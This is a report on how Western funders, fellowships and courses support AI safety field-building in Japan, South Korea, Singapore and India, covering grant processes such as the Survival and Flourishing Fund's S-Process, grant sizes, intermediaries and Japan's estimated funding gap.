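# Western funding, fellowships and courses in the AI safety communities of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

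## The four communities and the programmes that reach them

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Alignment is the part that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most organisations that do this work full time are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Far fewer people do it in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, and many of them are volunteers. They get much of their funding, teaching material and career opportunities from abroad. Each of the four governments has set up an AI safety institute (AISI), a public body that tests AI systems or writes guidance on them.

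Field-building is work that increases the number and skill of the people in a field, as opposed to the research itself. Examples include running a course and renting a shared office for researchers. Much of the field-building in these countries depends on Western funders and programmes. Here, "Western" means that an organisation is based and makes its decisions in North America, Europe or Australia, whoever takes part. An Australian course that meets in Tokyo on Saturdays is Western even if everyone who attends lives in Japan.

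### From a first course to a paid post

Field-builders use the word "pipeline" for the sequence of programmes that takes a newcomer from a first course to paid work in AI safety. A software engineer in Bangalore who has read about the risks of advanced AI and wants to work on them would probably begin with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs such courses online and publishes their curricula. She would join a cohort, a group that takes the course together on a fixed schedule, usually with a facilitator. She would need no visa and could keep her job. She might also take the beginners' course that AI Safety India, a volunteer group, opened in June 2025. A newcomer in Tokyo could have turned to the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024), written by ALIGN's chair, announced the first introductory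 alignment course in Japanese for July 2024.

Technical training is harder to get in Bangalore. ARENA, a London programme that teaches the programming and machine-learning skills needed for technical safety research, requires five weeks of full-time attendance. But its curriculum is public, and the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which began in Australia, teaches selected parts of it on Saturdays over 14 weeks. According to *Announcing TARA*, the course is free for participants. They meet in their own city, write code in pairs with online guidance from a teaching assistant, and finish with a project. The syllabus covers the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reinforcement learning, model evaluation, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs.

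TARA has only recently reached Asia. Its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, reported about 75 accepted participants for the first round of 2026, in six cities including Tokyo and Singapore (*Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*). The programme's manager, Zac Broeren, listed twelve target cities for the second round, including Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad, and said that the final selection would depend on applicant demand and strength (*Zac Broeren's Quick takes*).

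The next step after training is a fellowship, a selective programme of weeks or months in which participants do a research project with a mentor, usually with a stipend. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers with established researchers, mainly in Berkeley, California. LASR Labs runs a similar programme in London. Impact Academy runs the Global AI Safety Fellowship, which finds technically skilled people around the world and places them with established research groups. Some fellowships don't require participants to move. SPAR arranges part-time projects with a remote mentor, so the engineer could do one from her flat. For MATS she would normally have to leave India for some months, and fellowships are the first stage of the pipeline at which leaving is common.

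The last stage is a paid post, and this is where location matters most. Jobs cluster in hubs, which are cities or shared offices with enough AI safety organisations for people to find employers, mentors and funders. Outside a hub, the engineer could try a university, a company or the government institute, or ask a foreign funder to pay for her own research. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, writes in *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan* that most research grants awarded in past years covered only 6 to 12 months of expenses. Few people with a mortgage would give up an engineering salary for that. In practice, people don't always follow the stages in order. They skip some, repeat others, or arrive with a doctorate and apply straight for a fellowship.

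### The funders

The early stages cost participants little because donors fund them. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It has funded AI safety since 2015, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given over $4 billion through it, but that total also covers malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. The fund can support charities in most countries, but individual researchers must first find a sponsoring organisation.

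EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to individuals and small projects from 2017 and still appears in older guides to the field. The new fund's grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many AI safety groups grew out of it.) Where applicants agreed, almost all pending applications to the old fund went to Lightcone Commons, a new pool that can pay individuals and organisations outside the United States, as *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains. The change matters in a place like Tokyo, where, by Koskinen's account, many researchers had heard only of Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund.

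Manifund is a website for regranting, in which a donor gives money to an intermediary, who passes it on to smaller recipients the intermediary knows. Each individual regranter has a budget to spend on projects listed on the site. Kyriacos used Manifund to seek $14,901 for TARA's first course, in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*. Some of the funds share donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who back the two largest funders described here, are also both among the backers of Lightcone Commons.

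### Japan

Japan's community is the best documented of the four, largely because Koskinen spent about 120 hours compiling its finances. The figures are estimates, and Koskinen had an interest in them as someone who runs one of the groups and was making a case for funding, but the spreadsheet behind them is public. Occasional gatherings began in 2018 and became regular with AI Safety Tokyo. Koskinen dates that group to January 2023, but according to its own page, members met weekly from 2022. It now holds a monthly study session, or *benkyōkai*.

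ALIGN is the more academic of the older groups. Its chair, Takahashi, works at Keio University and the national research institute RIKEN. In mid-2024, Takahashi put ALIGN's volunteer community at about 100 active members on Slack. Shiba AI Lab has around 35 researchers who have presented work at ICML and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. Another 25 or so people are independent researchers, and AGI Hub tries to interest the general public. If nobody appears twice in Koskinen's list, the groups and independents total roughly a hundred people, almost none of whom are paid a salary for this work.

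The Japan AISI opened in 2024, the third such institute in the world by Takahashi's count. According to Koskinen, it has about 30 employees and a $56 million budget. It reports to an agency under the trade ministry and works mostly on standards, evaluations and international coordination. Little of its money goes to the volunteer groups.

### Singapore

The most prominent independent organisation in Singapore is the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), which offers shared office space and runs talks and hackathons. Singapore Management University also has a student group, Align AI. BlueDot Impact held its first community event in the city together with SASH, and the booking page for its *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore* shows 91 attendees. This suggests some interest in AI safety but does not measure how many people in Singapore work on it.

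The state is a much larger presence. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (a government agency) and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University share the institute's work. The centre has had a S$50 million public grant since October 2022 for research on trust technologies in general, not only AI safety. Its staff test whether safety measures work in languages other than English. They have worked with the Japanese institute to translate safety benchmarks and with the Korean one to study how AI agents leak data during routine tasks.

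### South Korea

Very few published accounts describe independent AI safety groups in South Korea. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory that volunteers at AISafety.com last updated on 30 March 2026, has entries for Tokyo, Singapore, Taipei, Hong Kong, Hanoi and several places in India, but none for any South Korean city. Neither of TARA's 2026 rounds targeted a South Korean city. An English-language directory could easily miss groups that work only in Korean or only inside a university, so these absences are weak evidence that South Korea has no independent groups, but better evidence that Western funders and programmes have no regular local partner there.

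South Korea does have an active government institute with ties to industry. The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* describes a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies that signed up to work with it on the same day. According to the OECD, the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for the institute. The institute's plans include alignment, which its *AI Safety Research* page lists under long-term risks. But its director, Kim Myung-joo, told Yoo (2025) in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that institutes around the world were turning from theoretical threats to malicious uses of AI. He also expected a sharply larger budget for 2026.

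FAR.AI, a Berkeley research organisation, brought nearly 200 people to Seoul for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* on 6 July, timed to coincide with ICML. A professor from KAIST, the Korean science and technology university, sat on its programme committee. The same week, the Ministry of Science and ICT hosted the Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security, whose partners included the security company AIM Intelligence and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. These meetings show that Korean academics and officials know the Western field, but a newcomer in Seoul still has no obvious second step after an online course.

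### India

India has several named groups, but there is no reliable count of their members. AI Safety India works with students and early-career researchers. Safety & Alignment Research India (SAAR) gives technical researchers a place to collaborate, mostly online. The directory also lists student groups at BITS Pilani and the National Institute of Technology in Agartala. Other activity is more informal. *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0* describes a week-long alignment retreat in a southern hill town. Its organisers hoped the retreat would start a community. On 4 February 2026, shortly before the government's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Indian organisers compared their work and priorities at BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*.

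India's AI safety community is small for a country of its size. In *Field Notes from India #1*, a field-builder calls it a village and complains that since the summit somebody has proposed another retreat, roundtable or "conclave" every week, and that almost none of the proposals explain what will sustain the work after the event.

India's official AI safety work took shape late. In June 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) were still examining whether the country needed a safety institute. The government announced one in January 2025, as a network of universities and other partners instead of a single laboratory, but little has been published about its staff or spending. There is at least some interest in the idea in Delhi, where about 100 people met in November 2025 to discuss what such institutes could do for the Global South, according to the Sri Lankan research organisation LIRNEasia (2025).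 In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) dispute some observers' conclusion from the 2026 summit that India had set frontier risks aside. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, had co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI.

### Two possible results

If the Bangalore engineer completes every programme open to her, the money spent on people like her could help build a lasting local agenda, with research questions chosen by people working in India and staff and funds that outlast any single imported programme. Or it could amount to recruitment for Western hubs, with the courses finding able people and employers in Berkeley or London hiring them. A funder who cares only about the risks from AI might be content with that, because a researcher who does good work in London may reduce those risks more than she could have done unpaid in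 Bangalore. But it would leave India about where it started.

Evidence for a local agenda would be salaried researchers who keep working after the grant or course that brought them in ends, senior people who can supervise newcomers without sending them abroad, and projects on questions that local people chose. Attendance and satisfaction scores don't measure any of these. Evidence for recruitment would mainly be where alumni live a year or two later, who employs them, and whether they still teach or hire at home. Institutions can also move abroad. The Technical AI Safety conference, which AI Safety Tokyo hosted in 2024 and 2025, took place in Oxford in 2026.

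The same programme can lead some people abroad and help others build the field at home, because the skills it teaches are portable. An exercise on the internals of a language model prepares a student equally well for a job in Berkeley and for starting a laboratory in Hyderabad, and her choice depends largely on which will pay her. TARA's organisers designed it for people who cannot relocate, yet their measures of success include places on further fellowships, some of them in London. Broeren reports that 9 of 15 tracked graduates from 2025 had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. However, the sample is very small, those graduates were in Melbourne and Sydney, and the figure does not separate those who left Australia from those who stayed. Fellowships do not always draw people away. Aditya Raj, the founder of AI Safety India, is a SPAR fellow.

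Koskinen knows about a dozen people who moved to Japan from overseas, did independent safety research for around six months, failed to find funding and left the field. Koskinen guesses that the true number is two to four times higher. Some had already been through MATS or ARENA. A trained researcher who disappears from Tokyo's community may therefore have gone to Berkeley or taken a job outside AI safety, and the only way to find out which is to follow up with individuals.

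## How philanthropic grants reach groups in Asia

The people who tried independent safety research in Japan and gave it up could not find funding, though the large Western funders could in principle have paid them. An application has to pass a first screening and a panel of evaluators, and the money often has to go through a second organisation's bank account before anyone in Tokyo or Bangalore can spend it. A small group can fail at any of these stages. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its method and the amounts its evaluators recommended, and its 2025 round included a grant to Singapore, so readers can follow almost the whole process.

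### From application to bank account

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund fill in a single form, at any time of year. The form also serves as a request for a speculation grant, a smaller and faster award that one of the fund's "speculators" can approve. Jaan Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses the speculators, some of whom are anonymous. Under the fund's rules for 2026, most organisations receive their speculation grant within a month of approval.

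A speculation grant matters more for the eligibility it brings than for the early cash. Only a speculation grant guarantees that the evaluators will consider an application in the main round, although an evaluator can occasionally add one directly. According to the fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure is not a success rate, because it doesn't show how many applications were never evaluated. An unknown group in Hyderabad has to interest one speculator before anybody is obliged to review its proposal properly.

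The main evaluation is called the S-Process, short for simulation process. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, took part in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six sat on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people who have little power. For each application, a recommender enters a marginal utility function, a curve showing the value of the next dollar given how much the organisation already has.

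A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the curves determine grants. A recommender has $300,000 to allocate. She values each of the first 100,000 dollars for a hub at 10, because they would pay the rent, and each dollar after that at 4. She values each of the first 150,000 dollars for a research group at 7, and each dollar after that at 3. Each dollar goes where she values it most. The hub therefore gets the first $100,000, the research group gets the next $150,000, and the hub gets the last $50,000, because 4 is more than 3. Each ends up with $150,000, even though she valued the hub's first dollars more.

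Tallinn enters a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar, and the software divides his money accordingly. Recommenders revise their curves as they argue with each other, and in 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts. The software adds a thirteenth, artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's curves.

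Tallinn's weights made a large difference to how much each group of recommenders directed. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness groups to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom group directed almost $14 million and the Fairness group less than $2 million. SASH, the hub in Singapore, got nothing from the Freedom group and a little from the Fairness group.

| Source of the recommendation | Whole 2025 round | SASH | SASH's share |
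|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $192,000 | 1.3% |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $0 | 0% |
| Fairness Track | $1.80 million | $29,000 | 1.6% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | $116,000 | 3.2% |
| Total (after rounding) | $34.33 million | $336,000 | 1.0% |

The hub got over a third of its money from the averaged evaluator, compared with about a tenth for the round as a whole. This suggests fairly broad support among the recommenders, which is unusual in a system designed to favour organisations that at least one recommender is excited about. The design could help groups in Asia because they have to persuade only one recommender, but it could hurt them if no recommender knows enough about them. The nine recommenders who agreed to be named are known for work in North America and Europe.

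Two adjustments come after the curves. Speculators had already awarded the hub $30,000, and the fund deducts such an advance from the final sum. (If the advance exceeds the recommendation, the organisation gets the amount of the advance.) Another $36,000 was a pledge by Tallinn to match, dollar for dollar, what the hub raised elsewhere by 31 March 2026. That left about $270,000 with no fundraising condition.

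Applicants choose whether to accept matching and at what rate, from 25 cents to 4 dollars for each outside dollar. Accepting it raises their evaluation, because the pledge should bring in other people's money. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British-founded policy institute, chose the lowest rate and would need to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. A young hub without established donors could hardly take that risk. Matching pledges made up 28% of the money in the round but only 11% of SASH's grant, so little of the hub's funding depended on raising outside money.

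The fund warns that, even after announcing a recommendation, it may not complete a grant that is too difficult or time-consuming for Tallinn to finalise. This is presumably more likely to happen to a foreign group with unusual paperwork than to an American charity. SASH's grant was to go to Impact Academy Limited, a separate organisation that accepts the money on the hub's behalf. Each round takes six to eight months from opening to recommendations.

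The recommenders thought the hub could use more money. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its software with larger hypothetical budgets. Impact Academy Limited would have received another $70,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and another $170,000 if it had been $15 million larger. The hub's share of the extra money is slightly larger than its share of the real round.

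No other recipient on the 2025 list is recognisably based in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India. Distance from a Western hub did not rule out a grant, since the ILINA Program in Nairobi got $369,000, a little more than SASH. The fund has grown very quickly since its round in late 2019, which totalled $2.01 million according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. A single Asian recipient is a poor result for a round as large as the 2025 one, though one round is limited evidence.

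Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April. The fund planned to announce recommendations in September and pay them by the end of the year. It is not yet clear whether any group in the four countries is among the recipients. Only part of the $20 million to $40 million budget is available to AI safety groups, because $6 million to $12 million is set aside for three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. That leaves $14 million to $28 million for the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks.

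### Asian groups and Western hubs compared

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund provides a small share of AI safety funding. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, estimates that it gave $35 million to AI safety in 2025, while Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million. Coefficient Giving's share is roughly 72% of the total for all funders in the digest, although that total counts some dollars twice because the funders also give to one another. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications, so being known to its staff may matter more for a volunteer group in India than writing a good proposal.

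The funders also make grants of very different sizes. The digest's totals and grant counts imply an average grant of about $1.8 million from Coefficient Giving, $390,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $26,000 from the regranting site Manifund. These averages are crude because a few very large grants can pull them up. Most volunteer groups in Asia need sums close to Manifund's average.

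AI Safety India sought funding on Manifund for a free ten-week online course for more than 100 people, but received no pledges or comments. Aditya Raj's proposal, *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, set a minimum of $6,710, almost all of it for software subscriptions, with every organiser and teacher working unpaid. The target of $34,210 would have added modest pay, including $5,000 for a programme director, or $20 an hour for 25 hours a week. The course was meant to lead to a research fellowship in India, modelled on MATS and ARENA, and then to published papers.

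One failed appeal is weak evidence about funders' attitude to India. The team was new to fundraising, its course overlapped with free ones from BlueDot Impact, and a regranter could reasonably have doubted that the group needed paid versions of both Zoom and Google Meet. But the proposal described most of the pipeline that India lacks, and the minimum it requested was about 2% of what Tallinn's fund recommended for Singapore.

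Grants may also reach groups that work across Asia through another organisation. The foundation Luminate committed $110,000 for twelve months in 2025 to AI Safety Asia, a regional organisation, but in *DotAsia Foundation* Luminate lists the DotAsia Foundation as the grantee. Luminate files the grant under "information ecosystems", so a donor searching only for AI safety grants would miss it.

In Britain, grants are larger and groups receive them repeatedly. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a research centre where several safety organisations share an office. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists a grant of $237,000 for its general support. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* lists $821,248 over two years for the office, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* lists $1,647,005 in March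 2025. The three grants, all from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, total $2.7 million, about eight times SASH's.

Fellowships receive similar sums. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* lists a grant of $1,015,101, awarded in January 2024 to the organisation now called ERA, for a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. The amount later fell to $767,585, according to Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*, which repeats the funder's grant descriptions. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists a newer grant of $2,344,072 for two ERA fellowship programmes and a conference. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists $1,686,290 for a summer programme that brings academics from other disciplines into alignment.

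Open Philanthropy has also made at least one direct grant to a local programme far from any hub. Its *FAR AI — AI Field Building* mentions $1.8 million for events and outreach by FAR.AI in Berkeley and $77,000 for AI Safety Argentina, which ran a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires. A similar grant to a university in Seoul or Chennai could follow the same kind of procedure.

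| Place | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Hub | $336,000, including $36,000 conditional on matching | 2025 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| India | AI Safety India | $0 of a $34,210 target | Undated | Ten-week online course | Raj |
| Asia as a region | AI Safety Asia | $110,000 | 2025 | Twelve-month project | Luminate |
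| Argentina | AI Safety Argentina | $77,000 | Undated | Six-month scholarships | Open Philanthropy |
| Britain | LISA | $237,000 | Undated | General support | Good Ventures |
| Britain | LISA | $821,248 | Undated, over two years | Shared office | Open Philanthropy |
| Britain | LISA | $1,647,005 | March 2025 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Britain | ERA | $1,015,101, later reduced | January 2024 | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |
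| Several countries | PIBBSS | $1,686,290 | April 2025 | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |
| United States | FAR.AI | $1,800,000 | April 2024, over two years | Events and outreach | Open Philanthropy |

The table has no row for Japan or South Korea. This fits South Korea's shortage of independent groups that could apply, but it is more surprising for Japan, which has several. Individual researchers in Japan have won short grants. The table is incomplete because Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant and, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the Long-Term Future Fund has not reported its payouts for a long time. That fund's grants ranged from $5,000 to $200,000, so any small Asian grants missing from the table are most likely among its unreported payouts.

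Coefficient Giving's donors have funded an office in Japan. Good Ventures' *Renaissance Philanthropy — Japanese Office* lists $150,000 in May 2025 to open it. The table omits this grant because it was meant to support research and development in general and came from a budget for economic growth and scientific progress.

The gap between London and Singapore does not by itself show that funders treat Singapore unfairly. LISA houses established organisations with many researchers, and a new hub would struggle to spend $1.6 million well. In Tallinn's 2025 round, SASH's $336,000 was more than the $289,000 for MATS, a far larger programme with other large backers. Some of the money in the British rows may also reach people from Asia. An Indian graduate who wins a place at ERA benefits from that grant, but the programme is in Cambridge, and a British organisation gains the experience, staff and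 record to show the next funder.

### What intermediaries cost a small group

A receiving charity is a registered organisation that accepts a grant on behalf of a group that cannot or does not receive it directly. This means a small team does not have to register a charity, keep audited accounts or employ people under its own name. The arrangement is common in the West too. On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, the American charity Ashgro receives all or half of eight grants.

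Sponsorship by a charity may be the only way for a group without charity status to receive a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports companies mainly in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and attaches stricter conditions elsewhere, so a research start-up in Tokyo would be better off with a charitable sponsor. In India, a nonprofit needs government registration or prior permission to accept foreign donations under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act. Since 2020 the Act has also barred recipients from passing those donations on to other organisations, so an Indian charity cannot simply forward a foreign grant to a volunteer group.

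The sponsoring charity usually takes a percentage of the grant and some control over it. A 5% fee on SASH's grant, for example, would be $16,800. The charity is legally responsible for the money, so it must approve how the group spends it. If the sponsor closes or changes its priorities, the group has to find another before its next application. The sponsor also has its own interests. andpurpose.world's *Call for Grant Applications* listed partners of Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, including research groups at Berkeley and in Montreal and the British government's institute, but none in the four Asian countries. The Singapore hub's largest known grant depends on Impact Academy, which exists partly to place people abroad, though nothing suggests that it steers the hub towards doing so.

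Regranting replaces some of this paperwork with personal trust. A Manifund regranter can decide alone, and the money can arrive within days, compared with most of a year in a large round. The applicant's plan and budget are published, which may help a good project find several donors. However, future funders can also see which projects were not funded. AI Safety India's page, for example, is marked "Not funded", with no explanation.

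BlueDot Impact, a new intermediary, began making grants in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports plans to expand them tenfold from $400,000. The grants are fast and aimed at individuals and new projects, which suits Asian applicants better than a search for million-dollar opportunities. But BlueDot receives money from Coefficient Giving, so a grant that reaches a reading group in Singapore this way may have passed through two Western organisations, each with its own view of what is worth funding. BlueDot also wrote the course that introduced many members to AI safety. Such a group will find it hard to work on questions that BlueDot's staff consider unimportant.

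With retroactive funding, a donor pays for work after it is finished and judges the result rather than the proposal. This helps people whom funders do not know, because a good translation or a well-attended course is better evidence of their ability than a list of references. However, the group takes on the risk, since its members must pay the rent and give up evenings for months without knowing whether any money will follow. A well-paid engineer in Singapore can do this more easily than a student in Agartala, but neither can hire a full-time colleague with money that may never come. AI Safety India's organisers had already paid for their earlier activities themselves, so they had in effect accepted this risk with no prospect of reimbursement.

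According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the average wait for a decision on a charitable grant is six months or more, and applicants often rewrite the same proposal for dozens of funders. The Lightcone Commons platform, built on the S-Process, is meant to reduce this. One short application can reach several donors, who split the cost of projects they all like, and an evaluator can recommend an organisation that never applied. The platform takes a 5% fee from the funders, of which 2% goes to the evaluators. It also draws applications from Manifund, so a proposal that found no funder there could be considered again. However, the evaluators earn in proportion to the money that donors entrust to them, and looking for small projects in unfamiliar countries may not be the best way to attract more of it.

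### Why funders stay close to the hubs

Funders seldom defend a preference for existing hubs as a policy, but their praise and complaints show their reasons, one of which is the supply of mentors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the lack of mentors and early research opportunities as a common obstacle for newcomers. It cites MATS as a success because, by the programme's own count, 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Experienced mentors live mostly where the jobs are, so a donor who wants similar results soon will fund training in London and Berkeley.

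Another reason is the work of evaluating proposals. Lightcone Commons says that good and bad projects are hard to tell apart, that judging them often takes specialist knowledge, and that many of the most effective grants are small. Checking a $30,000 proposal from a stranger can take as long as checking a $1.6 million renewal for an organisation whose office the grantmaker visits, so it is rational for a busy grantmaker to prefer the renewal, even if the small grant would do more good per dollar.

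Some funders make physical presence an explicit criterion. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme offers grants, office space and computing power, and gives priority to projects whose members want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Its stated aim is to counter the centralisation of computing power, talent and decisions in AI, but a researcher in Delhi would have the best chance of benefiting by moving to one of those hubs.

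The argument from mentors is strong for intensive research training, which three volunteers in Agartala cannot reproduce over Zoom. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the small sums that keep a local group running. The employment figures that support the argument also partly reflect geography. A programme in Berkeley has dozens of potential employers nearby, while an equally good one in Tokyo has very few, so the Tokyo programme's graduates will look less successful unless they leave. A funder who relies on this measure will keep concluding that hubs work best, and places without employers will continue to lack them.

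Coefficient Giving, which holds a concentrated share of the field's philanthropic money, expects that it is missing good opportunities and admits that it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research. It also says that policy groups benefit from donors who fit their political setting, such as European funders for work on European policy. The same reasoning should apply in Tokyo, where officials may respond differently to a group funded from California. This is a reason to find Japanese donors, though a Western funder could use it to justify staying out of Japan altogether. The argument is weaker for technical research, because a result on how to detect deception in a language model is equally useful whoever paid for it.

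Cost is a clearer reason to fund work in Asia. Koskinen estimates that safety researchers in Japan cost about half as much as in the United States and that Japan's funding gap is about $2.1 million, which is around half a percent of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. Low salaries alone don't make a grant good value, since the work may suffer if nobody nearby can supervise it. But the sums are small enough that a large funder could make several such grants and follow the recipients for two years to see whether they were good value.

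At least one recent call for proposals is aimed partly at these countries. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. The foundation listed Japan, South Korea and Singapore among its examples but not India, though it was open to other countries. The first application was meant to take under an hour, with a final decision within eight weeks. The deadline was 23 October 2026, so the last applicants should hear by mid-December. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, while AI Safety India's funding target was about a third of that minimum.

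## Why Japanese volunteer groups remain mostly unfunded

In 2026 people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications. Only requests for tiny grants succeeded, and the money went to event venues. Japan's groups held about 80 events in the past year by Koskinen's count, but almost everyone who organises them is unpaid. AGI Hub has one employee, who earns $1,250 a month, and TARA's three part-time teaching assistants in Tokyo together work the equivalent of half a full-time job. Koskinen puts the budgets of AI Safety Tokyo, ALIGN and Shiba AI Lab at about zero.

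### What $2.1 million would pay for

Koskinen spent 120 hours on work that included grant applications as well as finances, and several people who know different parts of the community helped refine the spreadsheet. It shows a funding gap of about $2.1 million for 2027. Koskinen defines the gap as the difference between the budget an organisation expects and the budget at which it would be most effective, so the figure reflects how much the groups want to grow more than how much they are struggling. With the money, the groups could go from 2.5 full-time posts to 44, about 35 of them for researchers. The estimate of how many people are worth hiring comes largely from those who would hire them or take the jobs.

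Part of the case is that researchers cost less in Japan. Koskinen takes an average mid-career salary of ¥6.5 million, about $40,000, and adds 50% for taxes, insurance and administration. For the United States, Koskinen takes entry-level research salaries of $80,000 to $110,000 and adds 30%. This brings the American cost to about $105,000 to $140,000 per post, or 1.8 to 2.3 times the Japanese cost.

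| | Japan, mid-career | US, entry-level, low end | US, entry-level, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $40,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |
| Employer's extra costs | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Cost per post | $60,000 | $104,000 | $143,000 |
| Multiple of the Japanese cost | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Comparing mid-career Japanese researchers with American beginners probably understates the difference in cost. But many of the people these groups hope to hire are software engineers, who may earn far more than the average Japanese researcher. AI Safety Tokyo's membership list includes a staff engineer at Google and a solutions architect at Amazon Web Services. The difference also depends on the exchange rate, and Koskinen's conversion implies about ¥162 to the dollar. At ¥120, the same Japanese post would cost about $81,000, and the American one only 1.3 to 1.8 times as much. Tokyo would still be cheaper,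 but a foreign donor who promised several years of salaries in yen would be taking a currency risk.

The $2.1 million total also doesn't match the cost per post. Going from 2.5 posts to 44 adds 41.5, which at $60,000 each would cost $2.49 million before rent and computing time. At that rate, $2.1 million pays for 35 new posts. To cover all 41.5, each would have to cost about $50,600, which leaves a salary of roughly $34,000.

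Koskinen's post doesn't explain the difference, but it could be innocent. Support staff may earn less than researchers, for example, or an organisation's expected income may cover part of the bill, although groups with budgets near zero can't cover much. A shortfall of $390,000, under a fifth of the total, is not alarming in an early plan. The bigger problem for a funder is that the money lasts one year. The groups would need at least as much again in 2028, or about $2.6 million if they grew by the 25% a year that Koskinen considers possible.

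Koskinen also gives a minimum of $426,000, which would remove the operational bottlenecks and employ seven people at $60,000 each. If the groups raised only that much, they would probably switch to a different plan. Koskinen's reasons are that so small a sum would suggest poor prospects for funding after 2027, that organisations become more effective per person over their first few hires, and that administration would take about 6% of the money instead of less than 2%. The point about first hires is reasonable, but it could equally support giving the whole $426,000 to one or two groups. A cautious donor might also consider seven salaries a sensible trial.

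### Why applications fail or never get written

People in the community gave Koskinen five common reasons for not getting grants, most prominently the time it takes. Winning a grant from a Western source can take 50 to 200 hours. At $30 an hour, based on a $60,000 salary for about 2,000 hours a year, that work is worth $1,500 to $6,000, or up to almost a quarter of an average Manifund grant. Independent researchers have to fit those hours around their research, often over many months.

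People also expect to need ten or more applications just to find out whether any funder is interested, and earlier rejections in the community discourage them from applying. Many know of only two funders, and some don't know that foreign funding exists, sometimes because of the language barrier. Others have plans that are too vague, especially volunteers who want to go full time but have had no time to work out what they would do.

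The last obstacle is that visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people from accepting foreign grants, and Japan has had no charity to receive the money for them. When Blaine William Rogers founded AI Safety Tokyo, he did not seek funding because of visa problems, which he later resolved.

Applicants gave all five reasons, and most of these explain why people don't apply, rather than why funders rejected most of the 20 to 25 applications they received. Only vague plans and legal barriers could explain a rejection, and a funder who had read the same applications might rank vague plans first. Koskinen does not report the funders' reasons, so it is hard to tell whether Japanese proposals do worse than equally good ones from elsewhere.

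Rogers also tried a less common way of raising money, offering shares in an impact certificate on Manifund. An impact certificate is a claim to the credit for charitable work, and investors buy shares in it hoping that a large donor will later pay more for them. This one covered the group's first year of study sessions, which Rogers had paid for himself. He set a minimum valuation of $60,000, about the lowest annual rate that large effective altruism funders paid group organisers. He kept 99% of the shares, so the 1% for sale was worth $600 at that valuation.

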